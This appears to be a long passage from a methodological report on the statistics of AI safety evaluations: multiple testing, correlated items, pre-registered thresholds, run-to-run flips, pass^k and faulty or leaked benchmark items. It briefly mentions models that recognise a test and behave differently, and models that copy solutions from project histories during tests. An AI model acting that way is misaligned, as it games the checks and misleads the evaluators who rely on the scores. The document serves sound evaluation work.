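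Drug regulators have used this rule for years. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies on trials that measure several outcomes. Some drugs must succeed on all of them. A migraine drug may have to increase both the share of patients free of pain after two hours and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. A combination vaccine typically has to succeed against each disease it covers. The FDA sees no need to correct for multiple tests in these trials because they can succeed in only one way.

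Requiring success on every outcome reduces statistical power, the chance that a trial of an effective drug succeeds. If each of two independent outcomes has an 80% chance of success, both succeed only 64% of the time. The FDA recommends a larger trial, with about 90% power for each outcome, which gives 81% for both. It also advises companies to think carefully before requiring more than two outcomes. The loss is much greater for a safety suite with floors on ten independent sub-tests. A good model with an 80% chance of passing each one passes all ten only 11% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing all ten, it needs about a 97.8% chance of passing each.

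The FDA calls relaxing each test to compensate "not acceptable", because it weakens the evidence on each aspect of the disease. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions a proposal to relax the level for each test. If a drug does nothing for either symptom, it has only a 0.06% chance of passing two independent tests at 2.5%, so both tests could be much easier and the chance of approving it would still be below 2.5%.

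The FDA's position is better for safety suites. The argument for relaxing the tests is based on a drug that fails on everything, whereas floors are meant to catch a model that is safe on nine hazards and unsafe on one. If two tests are each relaxed to a 15.8% false-positive rate, a drug that treats neither pain nor nausea still has only a 2.5% chance of passing both. But a drug that works well on pain and not at all on nausea would pass up to 15.8% of the time.

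The evaluator needs to correct for multiple testing when any single result can support a claim. In the FDA's example, a drug for burns might count as effective if it either speeds up healing or reduces scarring. With ten independent outcomes, each tested at a 2.5% false-positive rate, a useless drug succeeds on at least one about 22% of the time.

An alarm on each sub-test works the same way. Suppose Model C is already in use, and the developer wants an alarm if a new version gets worse on any hazard. An alarm set at seven failures in 100 will go off by chance in 3% of sub-tests when nothing has changed. Over ten sub-tests, the developer will get at least one false alarm 27% of the time.

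The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) notes that it works whether or not the tests are independent. To keep the chance of any false alarm across ten sub-tests to 5%, each sub-test is allowed a 0.5% chance, which here means raising an alarm only at nine or more failures. The share of runs with a false alarm falls to about 3%. But if the pass rate for one hazard really has fallen from 97% to 92%, the correction lowers the chance that its alarm goes off from 70% to 41%.

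Whether to correct the alarm therefore depends on what it triggers. If it only prompts someone to run 300 more items, a false alarm does little harm and a missed decline may do much more, so the developer might prefer to leave it uncorrected. If it leads the developer to withdraw a model from use, correction makes more sense. Researchers who publish comparisons should normally correct for the number they make. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of how safely agents use tools, corrected for 18 planned comparisons by requiring a *p*-value below about 0.0028. With around 252 results per condition, it could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 points, even before the correction.

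A developer who claims that a model is safe on all 20 hazards has to show it for each one. If the model misses the floor on one hazard, the developer may argue that chance alone would produce one failure in 20. That would be a fair reply to someone who claimed to have proved the model unsafe, but it does not show that the model is safe on that hazard. The right response is to retest that hazard with new items, under a rule agreed beforehand.

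### When items resemble each other

This arithmetic assumes that items are independent, but real suites often contain families of similar items, such as ten versions of the pensioner request with different names and banks. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the rest safely, so the ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

If families have *m* items on average and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family, the effective sample size is approximately

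*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If the 299 fraud items come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9 and the items are equivalent to about 157 independent ones. A clean result then shows a failure rate below roughly 1.9%, rather than 1%. To show a rate below 1%, the evaluator needs about 570 items. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into the formula for a clean result gives only a rough guide, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

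The loss can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. Results within a rule correlate at about 0.9, so the benchmark provides only about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation raises the margin of error for a model scoring 75% from 1.2 points to 7.5, which is too wide to separate the three leading models.

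Asking the same question many times has a similar effect. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses from only 350 prompts, each used with several models and settings. The paper estimates an effective sample of about 1,716 and reports that its published confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. Its main findings held when the data were reanalyzed by prompt. Running each item five times likewise adds responses but not items, and a report should state which it counts.

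The number of sources the items come from also matters. If all the fraud items came from one source, such as a particular exam or collection, no calculation could show how much the score would change with another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that benchmarks often draw their items from only two to ten sources. The paper also cites evidence that the usual normal-approximation intervals are unreliable for a few hundred items or fewer. Most sub-tests are that small, so evaluators should use exact limits like those in the first table.

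Designers with a budget for 300 fraud items should cover different kinds of fraud, using items written by different people, before adding variants of the same request. They can estimate the correlation between items from a trial run on earlier models and increase the sample size accordingly.

### Fixing the rule before the results

The error rates in this section hold only if the evaluator chooses the thresholds, the sub-tests and the number of items before seeing any results. Suppose the developer of Model D is allowed to drop one sub-test after seeing the results, on the grounds that its items are flawed. With 95% floors and 100 items per sub-test, Model D's chance of passing rises from under 0.1% to 47%. This can happen even if the developer is honest, because people look hardest for flaws in tests with bad results, and most sub-tests contain a few flawed items.

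Epstein set the AusClinBench threshold at 90% before running any model, then raised it to 95% in September 2026 after seeing results. Epstein is unusually open about the change and gives a clinical reason for it. Lowering the threshold would have deserved more suspicion. The change did not affect the verdict on the leading model, because its interval, 87.1% to 96.0%, includes both thresholds. Had the rule applied to Claude Opus 5.5, whose interval is 79.4% to 90.9%, the change would have turned an undecided result into a fail.

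The FDA tells companies to specify all their main outcomes and analyses in advance, and not to change the analysis plan once they know which patients received the drug. For AI, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, developers should state which results would indicate that a model has a dangerous capability and which would rule it out. They should also state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand.

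Williams and colleagues show why it helps to register hypotheses in advance. One of their three registered hypotheses was that their method would predict misbehaviour better than the previous model's rates did, and the data did not support it. Without registration, they could have reported only the categories whose rates had changed by at least half, where their method did better in 8 of 11. They do report that result, but readers can see that it was not the planned test.

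After fixing a threshold, an evaluator can still check how much the results depend on it. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, a task counts as passed if its overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 out of 5. The paper recalculates the results with cut-offs from 75% to 95% and with different component floors. The pass rates change much more than the ranking of the systems, and the floor makes little difference at the 85% cut-off. A safety report could include a table of similar recalculations beside its verdict. The people deciding on a model's release should know if it passes at 90% but would fail at 91%.

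## Checking whether items give the same result twice

A model that passes at a threshold of 90% but would fail at 91% might also fail at 90% if the evaluator ran the same suite again. Its score would change somewhat with a new set of items, but it can also change when the same items are rerun on the same model. For example, the model may refuse the pensioner item, the request for a scam message, in one run and write the message in the next.

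Item stability is how consistently an item gives the same verdict when an evaluator retests the same model under the stated conditions. The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes at least once over repeated runs. It never falls as runs are added, so a flip rate means little without the number of runs.

### Where the variation comes from

Language models usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely word. Many evaluators test at temperature 0 and hope to get the same response every time.

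Items often don't give the same result twice because of the way servers do arithmetic. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the other requests in the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a very slightly different sum. If two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response continues from that word.

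Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested whether four small models refuse harmful and harmless requests. At temperature 0, only 12–58% of the responses were identical from one run to the next, and 1.0–4.3% of the verdicts changed. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), at most one response in 100 was identical across two runs of the same model. The two versions of a response typically matched for the first 390–522 characters.

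Some set-ups do repeat exactly. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) compared 12,018 pairs of outputs generated with different random seeds, and every pair matched. Changing the number format used in the calculations altered 36–53% of the outputs but did not change the safety rates. An evaluator can't tell from the temperature setting alone whether their set-up will repeat exactly.

The judge adds variation even when the response stays the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, at temperature 0 and with the answers fixed. Three runs with this same setup gave total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But between each pair of runs, an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss).

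Choosing the better of two answers is probably harder than spotting a refusal, so a safety judge may well be more consistent than this. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 43.4% of the prompts it had rated as exact ties, but on only about 5% of those where it had a clear preference. In a safety suite, the close calls are likely to be answers that only partly comply, such as a vague scam message with a warning attached.

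A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a repeatability of 0.992 out of 1 for Qwen 3 8B on one benchmark, against 0.958 for Claude Opus 4.6. When the two answers swapped places, however, Qwen changed its verdict on 18.9% of the items and Opus on 3.8%. In Yorke's experiment, GPT-4.1 became much more consistent when it had to give a verdict without reasoning, but in one such set-up the share of prompts it called ties also rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

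Safety judges also react to details that shouldn't matter. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewording the judges' policy changed the pass/fail result for 2.9–7.4% of items. *Style Over Substance* (2026) put the same wrapper text around the same replies and found that one judge changed 19.9% of its verdicts, while others changed 0.4–3.5%. Human annotators checked 100 of these changes and confirmed 90 as mistakes by the judge.

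The wording of an item can also affect the result. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, which is whether the result stays the same when the same prompt is run again, from perturbation stability, which is whether it stays the same when irrelevant details of the prompt change. A model that refuses the pensioner request 100 times in a row, but complies when the message names a different bank, has perfect sampling stability on that item but poor perturbation stability.

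Agents are tested in an environment that may not behave the same way twice. A website may load slowly, or a file may be left over from an earlier task. Song describes test software that plays back recorded tool responses in a fixed order. If the recording has the submission before the policy, but the agent looks up the policy first, it receives the wrong record and fails, even though either order would have been fine. Song's remedy is to match each response to the agent's request. The software should also clear the agent's memory between cases so that their order doesn't affect the results.

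An evaluator can separate these sources by repeating one step at a time and keeping the rest fixed.

| Source of variation | What stays fixed | What the evaluator repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The saved responses | The judging |
| Hardware and batching | The prompt and settings, at temperature 0 | The response |
| Random sampling | The prompt and settings, at the temperature used in practice | The response, with different seeds |
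| Wording | The meaning of the request and the settings | The item, in several versions |
| Environment | The agent's recorded actions | The actions, in a freshly started environment |

Evaluators should test the judge's consistency first, because every new response also needs a new verdict. Suppose 3% of verdicts change when the judge regrades saved responses, and 8% change when the model writes new ones at temperature 0. Most of the instability then comes from changes in the responses, though their contribution isn't exactly the 5-point difference.

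Regrading saved responses takes far fewer resources than generating new ones, but it isn't a substitute. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* had a judge grade one set of saved outputs five times and took the majority verdict. One model's low rate in that set did not recur in a second run, or when the model wrote eight responses per prompt. Regrading could not have revealed this, because the judge graded the same text each time.

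### Larsen's study of refusals

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often models switch between refusing and complying when given the same harmful request repeatedly. The study dates from December 2025, and the figures here are from its October 2026 revision. It used 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. This gave 70,080 responses, which a judge model labelled as refusing, partly complying or complying.

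Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of its responses that have the most common label:

index = max(*n*(refuse), *n*(partial), *n*(comply))/20

If a model refuses the pensioner item 12 times, partly complies five times and fully complies three times, the index is 12/20, or 0.6. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. The index measures consistency, so a prompt that the model always complies with scores 1. A prompt that produces 19 refusals and one full set of bomb-making instructions scores 0.95 and counts as stable.

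The table shows the flip rates with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

| Model | All 20 responses | Five responses at temperature 0 | Five responses at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The first column overstates what most evaluators would see, because it mixes four temperatures and most suites use one. It also counts a change from refusal to partial compliance as a flip. When Larsen merged the three labels into two, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% with partial compliance counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% with it counted as safe.

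Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge, which Larsen had left at its default temperature. Llama gave five identical responses to 643 prompts, and the judge labelled them inconsistently on only one prompt. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 prompts, and the judge was inconsistent on nine. So at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge alone. The judge probably caused more, since this check only works when all five responses match exactly.

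Requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than any other kind. The 112 copyright prompts had a mean index of 0.568 and 89.3% were unstable, while the 15 self-harm prompts had a mean index of 0.990 and none was unstable. Larsen suggests that the instability reflects model uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. The result fits the HarmBench audit, where copyright most clearly needed its own score.

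Larsen assigned the categories by searching the prompts for keywords, so they are rough. The rates for copyright, hacking and misinformation together imply about 132 unstable prompts, more than any of the four models had in total, so some prompts may have been counted in two categories. The gap between copyright and self-harm is too large for double counting to explain.

Larsen warns that larger models may behave differently. Searches in October 2026 found no replication on that year's frontier models.

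### Why a steady total proves little

A suite can score 95.1% on one run and 94.8% on the next even if many of its items gave different results.

Three hypothetical models each average 95% on 1,000 items. The first always passes 950 items and always fails the other 50, so it scores 95% every time. The second always passes 900 items and passes each of the other 100 half the time. Its number of failures has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 items, or 0.5 points, so about 96% of its runs score between 94% and 96%. The third has a 5% chance of failing each item on each run.

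| | Always fails 50 items | Fails 100 items half the time | Fails every item 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Failed items that pass on the next run | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Items passed in all of ten runs | 95% | 90% | 60% |

These models have nearly the same total scores, but a developer would have to treat them very differently. The first model has 50 faults that anyone can reproduce. The second has 100 unstable items, and a single run reveals only about half of them. If the developer compared two runs of the second model as if they were two versions, about 25 items would change from pass to fail and about 25 from fail to pass, although the model had not changed.

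The totals hold steady because changes in opposite directions cancel. In Yorke's first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also found that their changed verdicts nearly cancelled, but they warn that this is not guaranteed in other tests.

### Passing every run

The formula for clean results also applies to repeated runs of one item. If the item has a failure rate of *p* on each run, the model passes *k* independent runs in a row with probability

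(1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that fails an item 5% of the time has a 95% chance of passing it in one run, a 77% chance of passing it in all of five runs, and a 60% chance of passing it in all of ten. An evaluator needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

For a whole suite, pass^k is the share of items that the model passes in all *k* runs. Its expected value is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over the items. This average depends on how the failures are distributed across items, so a total score alone is not enough to calculate it. Among the three models above, pass^10 ranges from 60% to 95%. Sixty per cent is the lowest expected value possible with an average score of 95%, and it occurs when every item is equally likely to fail.

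An evaluator with more than *k* runs can use all of them. If the model passed an item in *c* out of *n* runs, the estimate for that item is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only passes. Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. For nine passes in ten runs and *k* = 5, the estimate is 126/252, or 50%. Raising the observed pass rate of 0.9 to the fifth power gives 59%, but that method overestimates on average.

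The closest evidence on current frontier models is from *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 110 harmless office requests that could go wrong, such as putting a meeting about an employee's poor performance on a calendar the whole company can see. Each agent tried each task five times. GPT-6 Astra avoided every unsafe action in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%.

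These rates come from difficult tasks, not typical office work. The researchers picked the original tasks because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had acted unsafely on them in two out of three runs, and then used AI to generate more tasks from them.

Li and colleagues also report pass@5, the share of tasks with at least one safe attempt in five. DeepSeek scored higher than Gemini on this measure (51.8% against 46.4%) but much lower on pass^5. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the flip rate over five runs, which is the share of tasks with both safe and unsafe attempts. It was about 23% for Gemini and 43% for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek was less predictable, although Gemini failed all five attempts on more tasks.

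GPT-5.6 Sol also served as the judge, and agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90.0% of 300 attempts. A judge's mistakes add up under pass^k. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of safe attempts, a model that is always safe will still fail 9.6% of the tasks over five runs (1 − 0.98⁵).

Fixed rules avoid this problem. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used programs to check whether coding agents had caused harm. For example, a program could search the receiving server's records for a leaked password. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, caused harm on 20.9% of the tasks.

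Repeated runs can also show whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks. Suppose an agent causes harm on 40% of tasks in a single run, and on 50% at least once in four runs. If every task had the same 40% failure rate and the runs were independent, the agent would cause harm at least once on about 87% of tasks in four runs. So most of this agent's failures recur on the same tasks, and it fails a smaller group of tasks only sometimes. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, found more failing cases for every model when runs were repeated, and most of the increase came in the first few runs.

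*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) found much less variation when it repeated the evaluation of existing results from seven models. None of the 281 results it could evaluate changed across repetitions. But it had already set aside 11 results that it could not reproduce at the start, and those are the most likely to be unstable.

### How many runs to use

The number of runs needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Larsen measured how often a small sample gives the same majority label as the full set of responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. Using three responses raised agreement at temperature 1.0 to 94.8%. Larsen therefore recommends one response at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

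This advice is reasonable if you want to know what the model usually does. It doesn't help much with rare failures, because a model that refuses a request 19 times out of 20 gets the same majority label as one that always refuses. In Larsen's data, the model complied at least once in 20 responses for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. For half of those, a user who kept asking could expect a harmful answer within about two attempts.

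To estimate a failure rate, you need more runs. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 safety prompts on four models at temperature 0, three times each and then 100 times each. Every model had fewer prompts with no failures in the longer test, as expected when a model has more chances to fail. Some of the clean results after three runs were therefore luck. The estimated failure rates stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 responses per prompt. Broadwater cautions that repeated responses may not be fully independent, for example because they come from the same server, which would make the estimates less certain than they look.

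*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) examined scores for a whole test rather than for single prompts. For safe models, the score from one run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points, and the score from nine runs differed by 0.9 points. The 0.9-point figure understates the error because the nine runs were drawn from the same ten. The 8.3-point figure is a better guide to how far off a single run can be.

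A designer with a limited budget can concentrate repeat testing on critical items and grave hazards, where one failure in 20 runs could change the decision. For a sub-test on politeness, the money is better spent on more items.

### What to do with unstable items

Suppose a model fails the pensioner item on 40% of runs, and the evaluator runs the item up to five times. Whether the model passes the item depends heavily on how the evaluator treats runs that give different results.

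| Treatment | Result for an item with a 40% failure rate |
|---|---|
| Average the runs | Contributes 60% of a pass on average |
| Take the majority of five runs | Passes 68% of the time |
| Require a pass in all five runs | Passes 8% of the time |
| Rerun until it passes, up to five times | Passes 99% of the time |
| Exclude it if the five runs disagree | Disappears from the suite 91% of the time |

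Averaging the runs keeps the most information and gives the best estimate of how often users will get an unsafe response. It suits most sub-tests with a minimum pass rate. For a critical item, requiring a pass in every run is usually better, because one response with instructions for a nerve agent can do harm even if the model refuses in the other four runs. A person should then check the failed responses.

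If a model writes the scam message for 40% of the users who request it, a majority vote can hide those failures, and extra runs make this worse. The item passes 85% of the time with 25 runs and about 98% with 101, because the vote converges on what the model does most often, which is to refuse.

A majority vote makes sense when the judge gives several verdicts on the same response. If the judge labels one saved response safe four times and unsafe once, the response hasn't changed, so the disagreement comes from the judge. The evaluator can take the majority verdict on each response and then average over the responses.

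Rerunning only the failed items is worse than taking a majority vote, because it gives failures a second chance without rechecking the passes. If a model fails 100 of 1,000 items half the time and always passes the rest, it fails about 50 items on the first run, and about 25 of those pass on the second. If the evaluator keeps the better result for each item, the score rises from about 95% to 97.5%, although the model hasn't changed.

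Averaging the reruns with the original failure doesn't help much. If each of 1,000 items has a 5% failure rate and the evaluator runs the 50 failed items nine more times each, those items will average a failure rate of 14.5%. The other 950 still count as perfect, so the suite's failure rate comes out at about 0.7% instead of 5%. To avoid this, the evaluator should set the number of runs for each item in advance, varying it by severity if necessary. Rerunning failed items is still useful for finding out what went wrong, as long as the reruns don't count toward the score.

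Similarly, if a website was down, the evaluator should repeat every run affected by the outage, including those that passed. In a dangerous-capability suite, rerunning only the successful attacks biases the result by making the model look less capable. The strict rule for such a suite is to count a task as solved if the model solves it in any run, since an attacker can also try again.

Programmers have the same trouble with flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next although the code hasn't changed. Typical causes are timing, network connections and data left behind by an earlier test. Rerunning the tests until they all pass, or disabling the flaky one, can hide a real bug, since the program itself may fail only when two things happen in a particular order.

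Song adopts a strict rule from this tradition. A case that reproduces a real incident stays in the test set after the developers fix the fault. The developers may update or retire the case after a formal review, but never because it is blocking a release.

A flaky software test often has a fault in the test itself, but a language model's behaviour does vary, so an unstable item is often a correct finding about the model. Excluding the item removes that evidence. For the three models above, excluding unstable items after ten runs would give a score of 100% to the model that fails 100 items half the time. In Larsen's data, excluding unstable prompts would leave only about 12 of the 112 copyright prompts.

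Excluding an item is easier to defend when the instability comes from the judge or the environment. If the judge gives the same saved response different verdicts, the item has no usable result until someone rewrites its grading instructions. The evaluator should still report the exclusions for each sub-test, as with missing results.

### Whether a second run would give the same verdict

Item stability matters to a release decision mainly because it can change the verdict. Decision consistency is the chance that a second full run gives the same verdict as the first. If the model passes the suite with probability *q*, and the runs are independent, two runs agree when both pass or both fail:

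decision consistency = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

A model with a 90% chance of passing gets the same verdict twice 82% of the time. The chance of matching verdicts is lowest, at 50%, for a model that passes half the time.

A verdict can be much less stable than the total score. Suppose a suite has ten sub-tests of 100 items, with a 90% floor on each, and a model clears the same nine floors on every run. In the tenth sub-test, it always passes 86 items, always fails four, and passes each of the other ten half the time. Its average there is 91%, but it reaches the floor only when it passes at least four of the ten unstable items, which happens 83% of the time. The decision consistency, or the chance that two runs give the same verdict, is therefore 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%. The total score has a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points, because only ten of the 1,000 items ever change between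 runs.

The simplest way to estimate decision consistency is to run the whole suite several times and calculate how often pairs of runs give the same verdict. If a model passes seven runs out of ten, there are 45 pairs. Both runs pass in 21 of them and both fail in three, so the estimate is 24/45, or 53%. Ten full runs are expensive, but two runs provide only one pair.

An evaluator who has five results for each item can simulate the reruns instead. A program picks one of the five results at random for each item, which produces one simulated run of the suite. It then applies the whole pass criterion, including the floors, the critical items and the rule for missing verdicts. After 10,000 repetitions, the share of simulated runs that pass is an estimate of *q*.

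With only five results per item, the variance of the simulated scores is on average a fifth too low, because an item that would occasionally fail may have passed all five times. The simulation also treats the items as independent, so if a slow server affects a hundred items at once, real runs will differ more than simulated ones. Two or three full reruns on different days are a useful check.

If decision consistency is low, the evaluator can base the verdict on the average of several runs. For the model above, applying the floor to the average of five runs raises the chance of passing from 83% to 94% and decision consistency from 72% to 89%. Averaging won't help a model whose long-run average is exactly at the floor, because it will still pass only about half the time, however many runs the evaluator averages.

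## Keeping the items and the criterion valid over time

Averaging repeated runs reduces chance variation, but it doesn't account for changes to the test or the model from one year to the next. Suppose a model scored 95% on a fraud sub-test last year and its successor scores 95% this year. The evaluator may have corrected some items, the successor may have been trained on others, and a new judge may have replaced the old one. If so, the equal scores are weak evidence that the two models are equally safe.

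| What may have changed | Effect on a behaviour score | How the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone corrected faulty items | Up or down | Score older models on the corrected items |
| Items leaked into training data | Usually up | Compare with new, unpublished items of the same kind |
| Nearly every model now passes most items (saturation) | Stays near the top | Score the remaining items separately |
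| A new judge replaced the old one | Up or down | Have both judges grade the same saved responses |
| The provider changed the model behind the same name | Up or down | Compare with saved responses from the original |
| The model recognises the test and behaves differently | Usually up | Look for improbable patterns of passes and failures |

### Faulty items in capability benchmarks

Some of the most detailed recent audits covered coding and mathematics benchmarks rather than safety suites. They are still informative because they found many faults even in items that experts had checked before release.

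SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding problems from real software projects. For each problem, a model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these 138. The most common flaw was that the tests rejected working solutions for lacking a detail the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

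The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a model struggled with. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so it failed about 19% of the problems, and faulty items could account for most of those failures.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human checks found 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while software engineers found 249 (34.1%). A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports an independent audit that estimated 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

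Some faults made tasks too easy, because the tests checked only part of the requested feature and an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the automated review in 4.1%, their largest disagreement. The top score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, which is higher than the share of sound tasks by either count, so the model must have passed some broken ones.

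FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written and vetted by mathematicians, had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in June, together 42% of the original 350. These changes raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts.

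Someone who only wants to know which model is best can ignore a correction like that, but a fixed pass threshold becomes easier to reach when every score rises. A test that rejects correct solutions also makes a model look less capable and therefore safer, which matters because OpenAI uses coding progress in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

### Faulty items in safety benchmarks

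Audits of safety benchmarks have had mixed results. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark built from records of agents' actions, five members of the team checked every record before release. They changed five of the safe/unsafe labels but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk or the kind of harm. A designer who divided the suite by the uncorrected finer labels would have put some items in the wrong sub-test, where they would count towards the wrong floor.

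The number of faults found also depends on how strict the review is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined the HH-RLHF test set, which contains pairs of responses and a human verdict on which is better. It flagged 450 suspicious pairs. One judge model confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three judge models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38.

Some faults are accidents. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports on 311 items from 24 benchmarks, several of which test safety. The items were read one by one, and the paper classes 89 as having a definite labelling error and 46 a disputable label or score. In MACHIAVELLI, a test of harmful and power-seeking choices in text games, dozens of items still contained placeholders that the software should have filled in, such as "Keep the $player_dice_4$ name."

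An item can have the right label and still be a poor test. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audits six benchmarks that test whether models recognise danger in pictures. For example, a question about photographing trains is harmless from above a rail yard but dangerous on the track. In one benchmark, MSSBench chat, the unsafe pictures tend to be larger. Labelling a picture unsafe if its longest side is over 640 pixels gets 82.3% of the labels right, matching or beating six of the seven commercial models tested.

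Barrios and Barrios released a corrected subset on which the rule does no better than chance. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8% on both the full set and the subset, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 79.2% and 79.5%. The commercial models therefore probably relied little, if at all, on picture size, though nobody could have known that from the original scores.

Evaluators can find some faulty items without reading every one. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for items that abler models fail more often than weaker ones. If the answer key is wrong, an able model loses the point for giving the right answer. Using results from 114 models on seven benchmarks, they ranked the items by how suspect they looked, and another language model judged that 95% of the top 200 had wrong labels. That figure is less reliable than one from a human audit would be.

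This method is less useful for safety items, because it works only when models disagree. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, and safety items made up a large share of those. If a lenient judge passes every model on an item, the results look normal, so a person has to read the item and some of the responses.

### Leaked and saturated items

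OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. Models can also find solutions during the test. The company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

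If the items in a behaviour suite leak, a model could learn to refuse those exact requests without becoming safer in general. To check for this, the evaluator can write new fraud items, keep them private, and compare the model's pass rates on the published and private items. Suppose the new model passes 98% of the published items and 90% of the private ones. The private items may be harder, so the evaluator should also test an older model that finished training before the suite came out. If that model passes 88% of both sets, most of the eight-point gap probably comes from the leak.

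Faulty items can also reveal a leak if the evaluator leaves them in. Land and Bikel found that the output of one reward model (a model trained to score other models' responses) matched 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. They couldn't tell whether the model had been trained on the items or whether its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

Saturation changes what a threshold requires. If every current model passes 60 of the 100 fraud items, a 95% threshold allows five failures among the other 40, so a model needs only 87.5% on the items that still distinguish between models. The evaluator can require a score near 100% on the 60 easy items and set a separate threshold for the other 40.

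### A different judge, filter or model

When the judge changes, the evaluator should have both judges grade the same saved responses. Suppose the old model scored 92% with the old judge and the new model scores 95% with the new judge. If the new judge gives the old model's saved responses 94%, two of the three points come from the change of judge.

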